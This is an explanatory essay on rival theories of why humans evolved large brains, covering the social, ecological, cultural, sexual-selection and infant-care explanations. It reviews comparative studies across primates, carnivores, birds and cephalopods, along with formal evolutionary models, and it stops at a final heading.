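Species differ in a similar way. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey by Simon Reader and colleagues, who searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, so species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others.

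Primate species whose members copy each other most also innovate most and use the most tools. This is fair evidence that these abilities evolved together, but it doesn't show which one selection favoured. If all three depend on the same memory and attention, selection for social learning alone could have improved the other two.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues then estimated general ability in 68 extinct primates, including hominins. They place its largest increase after the split between the human and gorilla lines, which they date to 10 million years ago. But they calculated each extinct species' ability from its brain volume, using the relationship between the two in living primates, so their estimates aren't independent evidence that ability grew. They also cite an earlier finding that general ability evolved quickly among primates while brain size hardly changed, which makes brain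 size a doubtful guide to ability.

An older formula that they describe shows how far such estimates can stray. Michael Beran and colleagues tested how flexibly 116 monkeys and apes could learn when the experimenters reversed which choice brought a reward. From the results they derived

score = 0.05 × brain volume in ml − 7.2

A late Pleistocene human with the average brain volume of 1,499 ml would score 68, and a person today with Tattersall's modern average of 1,330 ml would score 59. *Homo naledi* would score 18 and a chimpanzee 13. The formula probably fails for brains much larger than those of the animals that Beran's team tested, because otherwise the human scores would mean that learning has become less flexible since the ice age.

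Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local foragers lived well. The explorers were intelligent and often desperate, but they could not work out in a few months what the locals had learned over many generations. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich, extend this explanation to brain growth. They propose that selection enlarged brains because larger ones could hold and use more knowledge, much of it learned from others.

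The explorers' experience shows how much individuals depend on inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show that general ability played a small part in producing that knowledge. Someone had to notice that a poisonous plant became safe after soaking, and others had to understand enough to repeat the process. Culture best explains what happened after brains stopped growing. A child born 30,000 years ago could presumably have learned algebra if anyone had been able to teach it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned algebra despite having human teachers, so at least part of the difference between them and us lies in the brain.

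## What are the rival explanations of human intelligence?

The brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, or 400 kilocalories a day for someone who burns 2,000. A chimpanzee-sized brain would use about 120 at the same rate per millilitre, so our larger brain needs an extra 280 kilocalories every day, even when food is scarce. Gavrilets lists other disadvantages: children take longer to grow up, babies with large heads are harder to deliver, and some mental illnesses come with a complex brain. Selection would have worked against large brains unless some benefit outweighed these disadvantages, and researchers disagree about what that benefit was.

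### What rewarded intelligence, and what made it affordable?

Some well-known explanations concern how our ancestors got enough energy for a large brain, not what they gained from it. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that hominins with a better diet could manage with a smaller gut, because richer food needs less digesting. Guts use a lot of energy, so a smaller one would leave more for the brain. Richard Wrangham argues that cooking had a similar effect, because people get more energy from cooked food and can manage with smaller guts and teeth.

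Parents can also help meet the demands of growing a large brain. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* suggests that large-brained young, which grow slowly, survive because their parents go on feeding and protecting them. In its preliminary analysis of 18 primate species, young primates in species with relatively large brains took longer to reach breeding age but were more likely to survive to it. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* extends this reasoning to vertebrates in general. Parents that protect or nourish their eggs and embryos should be able to produce larger newborns, which should make larger adult brains possible.

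Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, argue that overcoming such constraints is necessary for a large brain but doesn't explain why one evolved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra 10 ml of brain gives people 1 per cent more children through better decisions, but the energy it uses reduces the number by 1.5 per cent, so selection works against it. If cooking cuts that loss to 0.5 per cent, selection favours the larger brain, although thinking is no more useful than before. But if the extra tissue had no benefit, people would have more children by using the energy for reproduction instead. Cooking could therefore explain when brains began to grow without explaining what the extra tissue was for.

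An explanation also has to account for how long brains kept growing. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that after a single change, such as the spread of grassland, brains should grow only until the drawbacks of further growth outweigh the benefits. For growth to continue, the drawbacks have to keep shrinking or the problems that larger brains help solve have to keep getting harder. Several of the theories below therefore include a feedback loop, in which larger brains create a need for still larger ones.

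Selection may also not have favored intelligence directly. In *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, Kristen Hawkes uses a finding by Barbara Finlay and colleagues that a mammal's brain size depends on how long its development lasts. If humans came to mature more slowly for some other reason, larger brains would have been a by-product, though our ancestors would still have needed enough energy to support them.

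### Rivals, allies and enemies

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates need much of their intelligence to live with other primates. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. An ape that hides fruit from a stronger rival, or wins over an ally before a fight, gets more food and more mates. Once its cleverness has spread, its descendants face cleverer rivals, so being a little cleverer than the others is still an advantage. The hypothesis predicts more deception in species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and Dunbar and Shultz accept that these species do deceive more.

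They object that it doesn't explain why primates stay in groups whose members exploit them. Hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture also have many chances to exploit each other, but they don't do so and don't have large brains.

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that primates in larger groups need larger brains to keep track of relationships. Living in groups makes primates safer from predators, but group members compete for food and want to rest at different times, and harassment can reduce females' fertility. Monkeys and apes cope by forming alliances, which they maintain by grooming. They also need to keep track of who supports whom, including animals that are out of sight. In a group of 10, each animal has 9 relationships of its own, and there are 36 among the others. In a group of 50, the numbers are 49 and 1,176.

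Social skill does seem to increase fitness, since female baboons with more social partners live longer and have more young. But the hypothesis explains monkey intelligence better than human intelligence. The average group size of living primate species ranges from 1 to 70, according to Muthukrishna and colleagues, so a forager band of about 25 is not unusually large. Foragers also deal with people in other bands, so the relevant group may be much bigger. The theory would then have to explain why only human ancestors needed such a large network, when baboons also had to avoid predators.

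Group life can even reduce the need to think. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) note in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that companions can reduce uncertainty as well as create it. For example, a monkey that hears another's alarm call doesn't have to spot the leopard.

The biologist Richard Alexander thought the main pressure came from other groups of humans. Once hominins had become good at finding food and avoiding predators, their most dangerous competitors were other hominins. Groups that planned and cooperated well defeated their neighbours, and the neighbours that survived were harder to beat, so no fixed level of intelligence was ever enough. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward later developed the idea. In Gavrilets's model, the ability to collaborate evolved more easily through conflict between groups than through shared tasks such as hunting, which supports part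 of Alexander's explanation.

Chimpanzees also raid their neighbours, but according to this theory they did not evolve human-like intelligence because food and predators still limit them. They therefore have less to gain from outwitting each other. The theory predicts that brain growth sped up after hominins came to dominate their surroundings, particularly where many of them lived close together. But nobody knows when that dominance began, and almost all the evidence on deaths in war comes from long after brains had reached their present size.

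### Food and climate

The anthropologist Katharine Milton proposed that diet favored intelligence in some primates. Leaves are easy to find, but ripe fruit is scattered and each tree has it only for a short time, so a fruit-eater gains more from remembering where and when to look. She compared two kinds of South American monkey and found that spider monkeys, which eat mostly fruit, have larger brains than howler monkeys, which eat more leaves. Diet can explain differences among monkeys, but chimpanzees also eat a lot of fruit, so it doesn't explain why humans became more intelligent than chimpanzees.

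Hillard Kaplan and colleagues (2000) offered an explanation more specific to humans. Foragers depend on rich foods that take years of practice to obtain well, such as large animals and buried roots. Adults therefore feed children for a long time, and people who live longer have more time to use what they learned. On this theory, large brains, long childhoods and long lives should evolve together. The theory also explains who supplied the energy, since skilled adults bring home more food than they eat. Chimpanzees feed themselves once they are weaned, so they have less need for a long apprenticeship.

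Ben-Dor and Barkai object that this process would eventually reach a balance because each extra year of learning delays having children. At some point, more learning stops being worthwhile unless the benefits of foraging skill keep growing. Dunbar and Shultz add that most primate species have no known feeding innovations and a few have many, whereas brain size varies continuously across primates.

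Evidence that good foraging leads to more offspring is limited but striking. Stuart Altmann studied six female baboons and found that those whose diet as yearlings was closest to the ideal mix of energy and protein lived longer and had more young. But baboons did not evolve human-sized brains, so a benefit from eating well is not enough to explain human intelligence.

Ben-Dor and Barkai propose a loop that would have kept making foraging harder. Early humans preferred the largest animals, which breed slowly and so recover slowly from hunting. As these became rare, hunters had to catch smaller, faster prey that gave less food for the effort. Better hunters could do this, but they also depleted the prey further. Other predators did not concentrate on the largest animals, which would explain why their brains did not evolve in the same way. The fat of large prey at first supplied the energy the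 brain needed, but hunting reduced that supply. The theory holds only if early humans specialised in hunting big game and were a main cause of its decline, and researchers dispute both claims.

Richard Potts's theory is that swings in climate favoured flexible behaviour. One advantage of the theory is that researchers can measure those swings without using evidence from hominins. Its main difficulty is that a large brain needs as much energy in steady periods as in unstable ones, so selection should have reduced it whenever the climate settled down. Potts could answer that people kept what they had learned by passing it on, but then culture explains much of the growth in brain size. The theory also does not identify a source of energy for the brain. To explain why other African mammals did not respond in the same way, Potts points to traits that hominins already had, such as an upright gait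 and a varied diet.

### Reasoning and learning from others

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that our ancestors entered a "cognitive niche", an idea that Steven Pinker later developed. Plants evolve poisons and animals evolve speed or armour, but these defences take many generations to change. A person who understands how an animal behaves can invent a trap within a day. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* uses the term "improvisational intelligence" for this ability to produce new solutions. Pinker thinks it evolved together with language and cooperation, because a good idea is more useful if people can share it and carry it out together.

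The theory predicts general reasoning ability, not just skill in getting food or dealing with rivals, and it fits the huge range of habitats that humans occupy. Pinker argues that only one lineage entered the niche because our ancestors already had several useful traits, including good vision, life in groups, hands that could hold tools and a taste for meat. But chimpanzees have all of these to some extent, so the explanation depends on differences of degree. The theory is also broad enough to include most of the other explanations. A person who invents a trap, deceives a rival or finds water in a drought is using improvisational intelligence, so the fact that people benefit from reasoning does not show which use selection favoured.

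Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put more weight on learning from other people. Genes can supply the right behaviour if conditions never change, and what older people know is useless if conditions change completely every year. In between, copying others saves the effort and danger of working everything out alone. Climate change is therefore part of their explanation, but its effect differs from the one Potts emphasised, because copying helps most when conditions do not change too quickly.

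The cultural brain hypothesis of Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues adds a feedback loop. People whose brains can hold more knowledge survive better, so the land can support more of them, and a larger group has more knowledge worth learning. Children who have longer to learn, and who choose good teachers, benefit most. The hypothesis predicts that brain size, group size and length of childhood will rise together, most strongly in species that rely on learning from others.

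Accurate copying is essential for this process. Suppose each generation works out 10 new skills and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The number of skills then levels off at

10/(1 − f)

If people pass on half of what they know, the group never has more than 20 skills. If they pass on 90 per cent, it reaches 100, and at 98 per cent it reaches 500. A fairly small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase what the group knows and make the ability to learn much more valuable.

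This helps explain why cumulative culture is rare. Where nobody knows much, there is little to copy, so a species has to start with individuals who are good at learning on their own. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, only a narrow range of conditions led to a human-like take-off. Very unequal reproduction, for example, tended to produce large-brained animals that learned alone, and more populations died out. The loop can also reverse, since people who lose access to knowledge, or copy it less well, have less use for a large brain.

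Dunbar and Shultz doubt that culture explains early brain growth, because the history of stone tools does not match that growth well. This objection depends partly on stone tools surviving when other evidence of knowledge does not. Archaeologists can't tell whether people who made the same handaxes as their ancestors knew more about plants or animal tracks, which also makes the cultural hypothesis hard to test. Nor does the hypothesis identify where the extra energy for larger brains came from.

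### Mates and babies

Geoffrey Miller argues that human intelligence evolved partly because people found it attractive. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and witty conversation, songs and good stories may likewise show that a person's brain works well. If people with a taste for clever partners have clever children who share that taste, the taste and the intelligence can increase together. The theory explains why people put so much effort into jokes and art, which do not help them find food.

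Sexual selection also easily explains why only one lineage became so intelligent, because sexual preferences can take almost any direction. On this theory, our ancestors happened to prefer intelligence, as peahens prefer elaborate tails. But for the same reason, the theory gives no grounds for expecting large brains to evolve. If only one sex had been choosy, men and women should differ in intelligence about as visibly as peacocks and peahens differ in their tails. They do not, so Miller proposes that both sexes were choosy. Dunbar and Shultz report that brain size across primates does not correlate with relative testis size or female promiscuity, two standard signs of sexual selection. This counts against mate choice as a general explanation of primate brain size, though mate choice could still have operated in humans.

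*The evolution of language by sexual selection* suggests that sexual selection could even have harmed a species. Neanderthals may have gained mates through their large brains but died out partly because they needed so much food. The theory is flexible enough to account for both the success of large-brained people and their extinction.

*Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) traces human intelligence to the demands of childcare. Adults with large brains have babies with large heads, which must be born early, before their heads grow too big. Such babies are more helpless, so they need more intelligent parents, who need even larger brains. The theory predicts that primates with more helpless infants will have more intelligent adults.

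According to Medical Xpress' *Did human-like intelligence evolve to care for helpless babies?* (2016), the loop requires large brains and the live birth of one baby at a time. Kidd says dinosaurs did not become highly intelligent because their young matured in eggs and did not have to pass through the mother's pelvis. But chimpanzees also have relatively large brains and usually give birth to one baby at a time. Upright walking may have made the difference by changing the shape of the human pelvis.

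Whether human babies are unusually helpless depends on the comparison. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* accepts that they are less developed than other newborn primates, but finds the picture less clear across mammals. Mammals that are born helpless usually have large litters, short pregnancies and newborns with closed eyes, none of which is true of humans. Piantadosi and Kidd can reply that kittens are born helpless for reasons unrelated to the size of adult cats' brains, so the feedback loop they propose does not apply to cats. They still have to explain why mothers could not manage by other means, such as help from relatives.

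### Why is it so hard to choose between them?

These theories are more compatible than they seem, because different causes could have acted together or in turn. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that a new way of foraging first made hominins depend more on each other and on shared knowledge, and that this dependence then selected for better minds. Cooking could have supplied the energy for larger brains, after which babies became more helpless and parents needed more help. If events happened in this order, Kaplan, Boyd and Richerson, Wrangham, and Piantadosi and Kidd would all be partly right.

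The usual division between social and ecological theories may also be mistaken. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that people obtain their food by social means, so someone who organises a hunt is solving both kinds of problem. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, call the division artificial. The same mental abilities can also serve several purposes. Holding back from an immediate reward helps an ape avoid fights and wait for fruit to ripen.

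Each cause can also change the others. Better foragers can live in larger groups, where there are more rivals, more teachers and more potential mates. Among living primates, large brains will therefore go with large groups, long childhoods and much social learning, whichever of these came first. Since every theory was built to explain large brains, more evidence of large brains does not help researchers choose between the theories.

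How well a theory does also depends on what it is expected to explain. Dunbar and Shultz list six findings that a good theory should account for, and conclude that only the social brain hypothesis accounts for all of them. But three of the six are about social life, and none specifically concerns why human brains became so much larger than those of other primates. Ben‐Dor and Barkai compare theories on a different set of five questions, and their own theory about prey does best.

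Brains grew in several branches of *Homo*, though not in all of them, so the question of why only one lineage went so far is also slightly misleading. Feedback could produce this pattern from small initial differences. Suppose something adds 10 ml to the brain, and each millilitre of growth creates enough extra reward for another 0.5 ml. The total growth is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 ml. If each millilitre instead leads to another 0.98 ml, the total is 500 ml. Two similar species could end up with brains of very different sizes, and the cause of the difference might be too small to find in the fossils.

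Researchers can make more progress with observations that some theories predict and others do not. Animals that live mostly alone are useful for testing the theories, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* looks at octopuses and their relatives. The theories also imply different kinds of mind. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* contrasts a mind built for outwitting people with one built for learning from them. The table lists the main observations that could help distinguish the theories, including some nobody has yet been able to make.

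| Observation | Theories that predict it | Theories that do not, or that it would count against | Is it established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size rises with group size in primates but not in most other mammals | Social brain; cultural brain, because primates learn more from each other | Foraging skill; climate variability | Reported, but researchers disagree about the cause |
| Brain size in mostly solitary animals depends on ecology | Foraging skill; cultural brain, which allows for large-brained animals that learn alone | Social brain and Machiavellian intelligence, as explanations for all animals | Reported for cephalopods |
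| Young children surpass apes at learning from others before they surpass them at physical tasks | Cultural brain | Foraging skill, if it selected for physical reasoning first | Yes, in one well-known experiment |
| Hominins made stone tools long before their brains grew much | Foraging skill; cultural brain; cognitive niche | Sexual selection and helpless infants, which do not predict the order | Yes |
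| Brains grew in unstable climates and stopped growing or shrank in steady ones | Climate variability | Theories in which the loop continues whatever the climate | Unknown; fossil dates are too imprecise |
| Brain growth sped up only after hominins were fairly safe from hunger and predators | Competition between human groups | Social brain, which relies on continuing danger from predators | Unknown |
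| A few people had most of the children while brains were growing | Sexual selection, in its simplest form | Cultural brain, which works best when reproduction is more equal | Unknown |
| Primates with more helpless infants are more intelligent | Helpless infants | No theory excludes it, but the others do not make it central | Reported by Piantadosi and Kidd |
| Brains shrank while societies and shared knowledge grew | Prey-size decline, because people turned to farming; cultural brain, if people divided knowledge between them | Social brain, in its simplest form | Shrinkage is likely, but its date is disputed |

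## Have tests and models identified the right explanation?

Nobody can rerun human evolution with smaller groups or a different diet, so biologists mostly test theories of human intelligence on other animals. If keeping track of companions selected for large brains, species that live in larger groups should tend to have them. Biologists call this kind of test the comparative method, and they usually carry it out with a regression equation:

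log(brain size) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × (candidate cause) + unexplained part

A computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. The equation includes body mass because large animals have large brains regardless of how they live. The number of interest is c, which measures how brain size differs between species that weigh the same but differ in, say, group size.

Shared ancestry complicates comparisons between species. Suppose 20 monkey species live in large groups and have large brains, but all inherited both traits from one ancestor. The combination evolved only once, so the 20 species are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. Researchers therefore use the family tree to estimate how similar related species would be from shared ancestry alone, and give less weight to similarities that ancestry could explain.

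*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) points out two drawbacks of comparisons between species that better statistics can't remove. First, the results are correlations. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that large brains might go with large groups because brains grew for some other reason and then made large groups possible. Second, researchers have to infer past conditions from present ones. A monkey species that lives in troops of 15 because of hunting might have lived in troops of 60 when its brain grew.

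### Group size or diet?

In the 1990s Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex tend to live in larger groups. According to Gavrilets, Dunbar also found that neocortex size did not seem to correlate with several measures of diet and habitat. These findings were the main statistical evidence for the social brain hypothesis.

Two studies published in 2017 weakened the case that social life drove the evolution of large primate brains. DeCasien and colleagues found that diet, but not sociality, predicted primate brain size. Like Katharine Milton, they pointed to the mental demands of finding fruit, and they added that fruit-eaters often have to extract their food. Powell and colleagues found that the results depended on the dataset, although ecological variables predicted brain size more consistently overall than social ones.

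Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, tested social and ecological variables together in 83 primate and 85 carnivore species. They measured sociality by group size and by a four-step scale from solitary to always living in groups. Their ecological variables were diet type, number of food types, number of habitats and home range size. They also included measures of life history (the timing of growth and reproduction), such as length of pregnancy, age at weaning and maximum lifespan.

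They scored each combination of variables by how well it matched the data, with a penalty for every extra variable. A gap of more than 6 points between two models is strong evidence for the better one, and a gap of less than 2 means little. Each row of the table shows how many points each type of model fell short of the best model for that row. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control movement.

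| Brain measure | Species | Social variables only | Ecological variables only | Life history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primates, whole brain | 83 | 24.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Primates, neocortex | 52 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| Primates, cerebellum | 49 | 52.5 | 26.2 | 8.5 |
| Carnivores, whole brain | 85 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Carnivores, neocortex | 44 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Carnivores, cerebellum | 38 | 31.8 | 16.5 | 0.9 |

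Ecological variables fit better than social ones in every row, but life-history variables fit better than both. Few researchers think that late weaning selected for large brains. A more common view is that large brains take a long time to grow, so only species whose young developed slowly could evolve them. If the variables that fit best were probably not the selection pressure, then diet fitting better than group size is not good evidence that diet was.

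The best model for whole primate brains included group size, a measure of sociality, as well as the number of food types, but the effect of group size was small. Doubling it was associated with a brain about 3 per cent larger. By the same formula, a group 1,000 times as large would be associated with a brain about 35 per cent larger, whereas the human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

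This calculation probably understates the effect of group size, because the model compares species with the same age at weaning and the same length of pregnancy. If life in large groups selected for larger brains, and larger brains required longer childhoods, then holding childhood constant removes part of the effect of group size. The same is true of diet.

The neocortex results fit neither explanation well. Dunbar's hypothesis is mainly about the neocortex, yet no social variable appeared in the best model for it. And fruit-eaters had a smaller neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, than leaf-eaters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding fruit selected for intelligence.

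*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) suggests that the right explanation may depend on the part of the brain. The study tested 11 social and ecological variables in primates. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions, which help with planning and self-control. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, was about as important as travel distance for the frontal pole, the region at the very front of the brain. It had a much weaker effect on the whole brain and no significant effect on the other region.

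### How Dunbar and Shultz answer

Dunbar and Susanne Shultz have two main replies to the studies that favour diet. The first is that a regression treats causes and constraints as competing explanations. If fruit only supplied the energy for large brains, diet would correlate with brain size even if finding fruit had never required much thought.

Their second reply is that group size is a crude measure of social life. A herd of 500 antelope may contain fewer lasting relationships than a troop of 20 baboons, so Dunbar and Shultz now put more weight on how closely animals bond, especially in pairs. Whether a monkey eats fruit is also easier to measure than how demanding its friendships are, and a badly measured cause looks weaker in a regression than a well measured one. Chambers's team found some support for this reply, as its scale of social cohesion was often a better predictor than group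 size in primates.

Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. If a correlation with group size supports it and the lack of one only shows that group size was the wrong measure, no result can count against it. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which measure of social life should predict brain size, and in which animals.

### Carnivores, birds and octopuses

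Shultz and Dunbar reported that birds with stronger social bonds have relatively larger brains. Hardie and Cooney (2022) re-examined social bonds in 1,886 bird species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*. They classed birds as solitary if partners stay together only for courtship, weakly social if most pairs split up between seasons, and highly social if pairs stay together.

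The weakly social birds had brains about 6 per cent smaller than the solitary ones, after allowing for body size and the other variables. The highly social birds did not differ significantly from the solitary ones. Birds that defend a territory all year had brains about 4 per cent larger than birds that defend none. Birds that pick insects off leaves and bark had brains about 7 per cent larger than those that fly out from a perch to catch them. Diet made no clear difference.

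These effects are real but small, with each variable accounting for only about 1 per cent of the variation. They also differed between groups. When Hardie and Cooney analysed 13 groups of birds separately, different variables predicted brain size in different groups, and in three groups, including ducks and geese, none of the variables they tested did.

Some variables, such as territory, are hard to classify as social or ecological. A bird with a territory has to remember its neighbours' songs and past intrusions, which is a social task, but it also has to remember places. The measure of bonding is also limited, because it covers only breeding partners and leaves out life in flocks.

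The evidence that ecology, above all the size of the home range, influences carnivore brain size is weaker than the summary of the study by Chambers and colleagues suggests. For whole brains, the best social and ecological models were only 1.5 points apart, too little to choose between them. Fertility was the only variable with a statistically significant effect, and species with fewer young per year had larger brains. The result for home range comes from the cerebellum, in a sample of 38 species. Carnivore brains also seem to lag behind changes in body size, so a species whose body has recently shrunk can look as if it had evolved a larger brain.

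Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a useful test of explanations for brain size because they are very different from primates. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago, most of them live alone, and some eat each other. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) tested predictions published before the data analysis. It drew on a search of 3,933 papers for information on 115 variables, and had complete data for 79 species on three of them: habitat, depth and sociality.

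Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size, by about 0.58 standard deviations. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, was 0.08 to 1.07. Species in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval, from −0.60 to 0.17, included zero. The team thinks the seafloor and shallow water provide more calories and are more complex places to live, but does not claim that these habitats caused larger brains.

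Publishing the predictions first prevents researchers from choosing a theory to suit the result, but the prediction about sociality was easy to meet. It allowed for a weak, negative or nonexistent relationship, so only a clearly positive one would have counted against it. The study shows that animals can evolve large brains with almost no social life, but social life may still have mattered for human ancestors, who had a great deal of it.

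Evidence from other animals is also mixed. Among whales and dolphins, species that live in mid-sized groups have the largest brains, and solitary reptiles have larger brains than social ones. But a recent meta-analysis of animal cognition studies found that sociality and cognitive ability are positively correlated overall.

Researchers could avoid the problems of brain size by testing what animals can do. In the most common test of self-control, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching for the food it can see. One large comparison of mammals and birds found that self-control correlated with absolute brain size but not with group size. But in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers and concluded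 that such tests often lack validity and reliability. For example, an animal might fail the tube test because it has never encountered clear plastic, rather than because it lacks self-control.

### The 60, 30 and 10 per cent model

Unlike correlational studies, formal models specify how a brain affects an animal's energy and reproduction, then calculate what brain size would evolve. The best-known model for humans is by González-Forero and Gardner (2018).

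In González-Forero and Gardner's model, people obtain energy by facing nature alone, facing it with a partner, competing one against one, or competing two against two, which represents conflict between groups. The researchers searched for the mix of these challenges that came closest to producing the adult brain and body of *Homo sapiens*. The best mix was 60 per cent facing nature alone, 30 per cent facing it with a partner, 10 per cent competition between pairs, and no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, it was 80 per cent facing nature alone and 20 per cent with a partner.

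These figures are shares of the challenges people faced, and they don't measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the model, facing nature alone makes brains grow. Cooperation makes them smaller, because a person can rely on a partner's skills instead of spending energy on a larger brain. Competition between individuals starts an arms race, but the resulting brains use too much energy to last.

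González-Forero and Gómez-Robles list the assumptions behind the model, and some of them matter a lot:

- Everyone is female and reproduces by cloning.
- The brain spends part of its energy on learning and remembering skills, and the only use of these skills is to obtain more energy.
- Partners and opponents are always the same age, and the mix of challenges stays the same throughout life.
- The chance of survival never changes, so being clever never saves anyone's life.
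- Each new skill brings in less extra energy than the one before. Human-sized brains evolve only if this decline is slow.

The last assumption might represent culture, because a skilled adult in a group that knows a great deal can go on learning useful things for decades. But the model contains no culture, and anything else that kept learning worthwhile would have the same effect.

Some of the numbers in the model come from measurements, such as the energy that brain tissue uses. Five others, including the energy that learning uses, were adjusted by hand until the growth curves looked roughly right, so the model's long childhoods and adolescent growth are not independent successes. Since the search had three adjustable shares and only two targets, adult brain size and adult body size, a close match is less impressive than it sounds. It is more impressive that the model can produce six species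 of *Homo* by changing little more than the mix of challenges and the returns from learning.

When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared a newer version of the model with the fossils, the results were mixed. The simulated brain of *Homo sapiens* grows over about 250 steps. If each step lasts 11,500 years, this matches the roughly 2.8 million years since our genus appeared, but they chose that length for illustration rather than estimating it from data. On the same timescale, the brains of Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach full size far too early. The brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

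The model also implies that early hominins got their food mainly by cooperating and later ones mainly on their own, which seems to be the wrong way round. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that this implication appears to conflict with what is known of chimpanzees, whose cooperation over food varies from place to place, but they also note a theory that our genus needed shared childcare before it could evolve large brains.

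### How selection on ovaries could enlarge the brain

González-Forero used this newer version in 2024 to study what selection was acting on. In the model, a woman's fertility depends only on her number of mature follicles, the structures in the ovaries that release eggs. Selection therefore doesn't act directly on brain size, but the average brain still evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

The reason is how the body develops in the model. Genes control how much energy goes to the brain, the ovaries and the rest of the body at each age. A girl whose brain gets more energy has less for her ovaries at first, but she learns more, obtains more food as an adult and can then support more follicles. Genes for a larger brain therefore go with fewer follicles early in life and more later, so selection for follicles also changes the brain as a correlated response.

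A simplified version with two ages and invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Leaving out a factor for the supply of mutations, the change in brain size is

(early covariance × early selection) + (late covariance × late selection)

Selection on early fertility is usually stronger, because not everyone lives long enough to have children late. For example, it might be 0.02 early and 0.01 late. If the covariance between brain size and follicles is −0.2 early and 0.5 late, the change in brain size is −0.004 + 0.005 = 0.001, and brains grow. If the late covariance is only 0.3, the change is −0.004 + 0.003 = −0.001, and brains shrink.

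Ecology and learning affect only the covariances. Where food is hard to get and learning remains beneficial, a larger brain yields enough energy to make the late covariance large. An earlier study found that brain growth required direct selection for brain size, but under the assumption that selection on other traits was irrelevant.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the large brain in this model a by-product, but whether it is one depends on how one defines selection. If the number of cubs a wolf has depends only on how much prey it catches, then longer legs make no difference among wolves that catch the same amount, so there is no direct selection on legs. Yet long legs would spread because they help wolves catch prey, and most biologists would call them an adaptation. The large brain in the model is an adaptation in the same sense, because it spreads by helping people obtain energy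 for reproduction.

The starting point also affects the outcome. If the simulated ancestors have small bodies, brain size can collapse under the same conditions that otherwise produce human-sized brains.

### Models of culture and conflict

In the cultural brain model of Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018), brains grow because they hold useful knowledge. Most conditions in the model produced animals that learn mainly by trial and error, a smaller range produced animals that learn mainly from each other, and a human-like take-off was rare.

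The model predicts that brains will be larger in larger groups among animals that learn from each other, but not among those that learn alone, so it can account for both the primates and the octopuses. This is a strength only if researchers decide how a species learns before they look at its brain, because otherwise almost any result will fit. Michael Muthukrishna also co-wrote the octopus study, so a test by a team with no stake in the model would be useful. The primate correlations that the model reproduces are weaker evidence, since many were known before anyone built it.

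Gavrilets's model from 2015 is about the ability to collaborate, not brain size. If n people each make an effort x, their group achieves n<sup>α</sup>x, where α is their collaborative ability. With eight people and an α of 1, the group achieves 8x, the sum of their efforts. With an α of 1.5, it achieves about 23x. Each unit of α also costs a share s of a person's fitness. When groups compete with each other and α starts at zero, it evolves towards

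α = 1/s − (n − 1)/ln n

For eight people and a cost of 0.2, this gives 5 − 3.4 = 1.6. If the cost is 0.4, the result is negative, so the ability does not evolve. With 25 people, even a cost of 0.2 is too high. The model shows that conflict between groups could have favoured collaboration if the cost of the ability was low enough and groups of fighters were small, but nobody knows what that cost was for any of our ancestors.

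The model's result for groups that are poor at working together fits chimpanzees, among whom a few males lead most of the hunts and patrols. But this supports only the part of the model about species that did not evolve the ability to work together well.

Gavrilets's results seem to contradict those of González-Forero and Gardner. Conflict between groups is the main force in Gavrilets's model, but it makes up only a tenth of the challenges in González-Forero and Gardner's, where working with a partner makes brains smaller. The difference comes from the assumptions. In Gavrilets's model a losing group can disappear, so everyone's survival may depend on how well its members work together. In González-Forero and Gardner's model nobody can die in a war, and a partner is mainly someone whose skills save you from having to learn. Finding out which model is closer to the truth requires knowing how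 often ancestral groups destroyed each other, which neither model can show.

### What would separate the theories?

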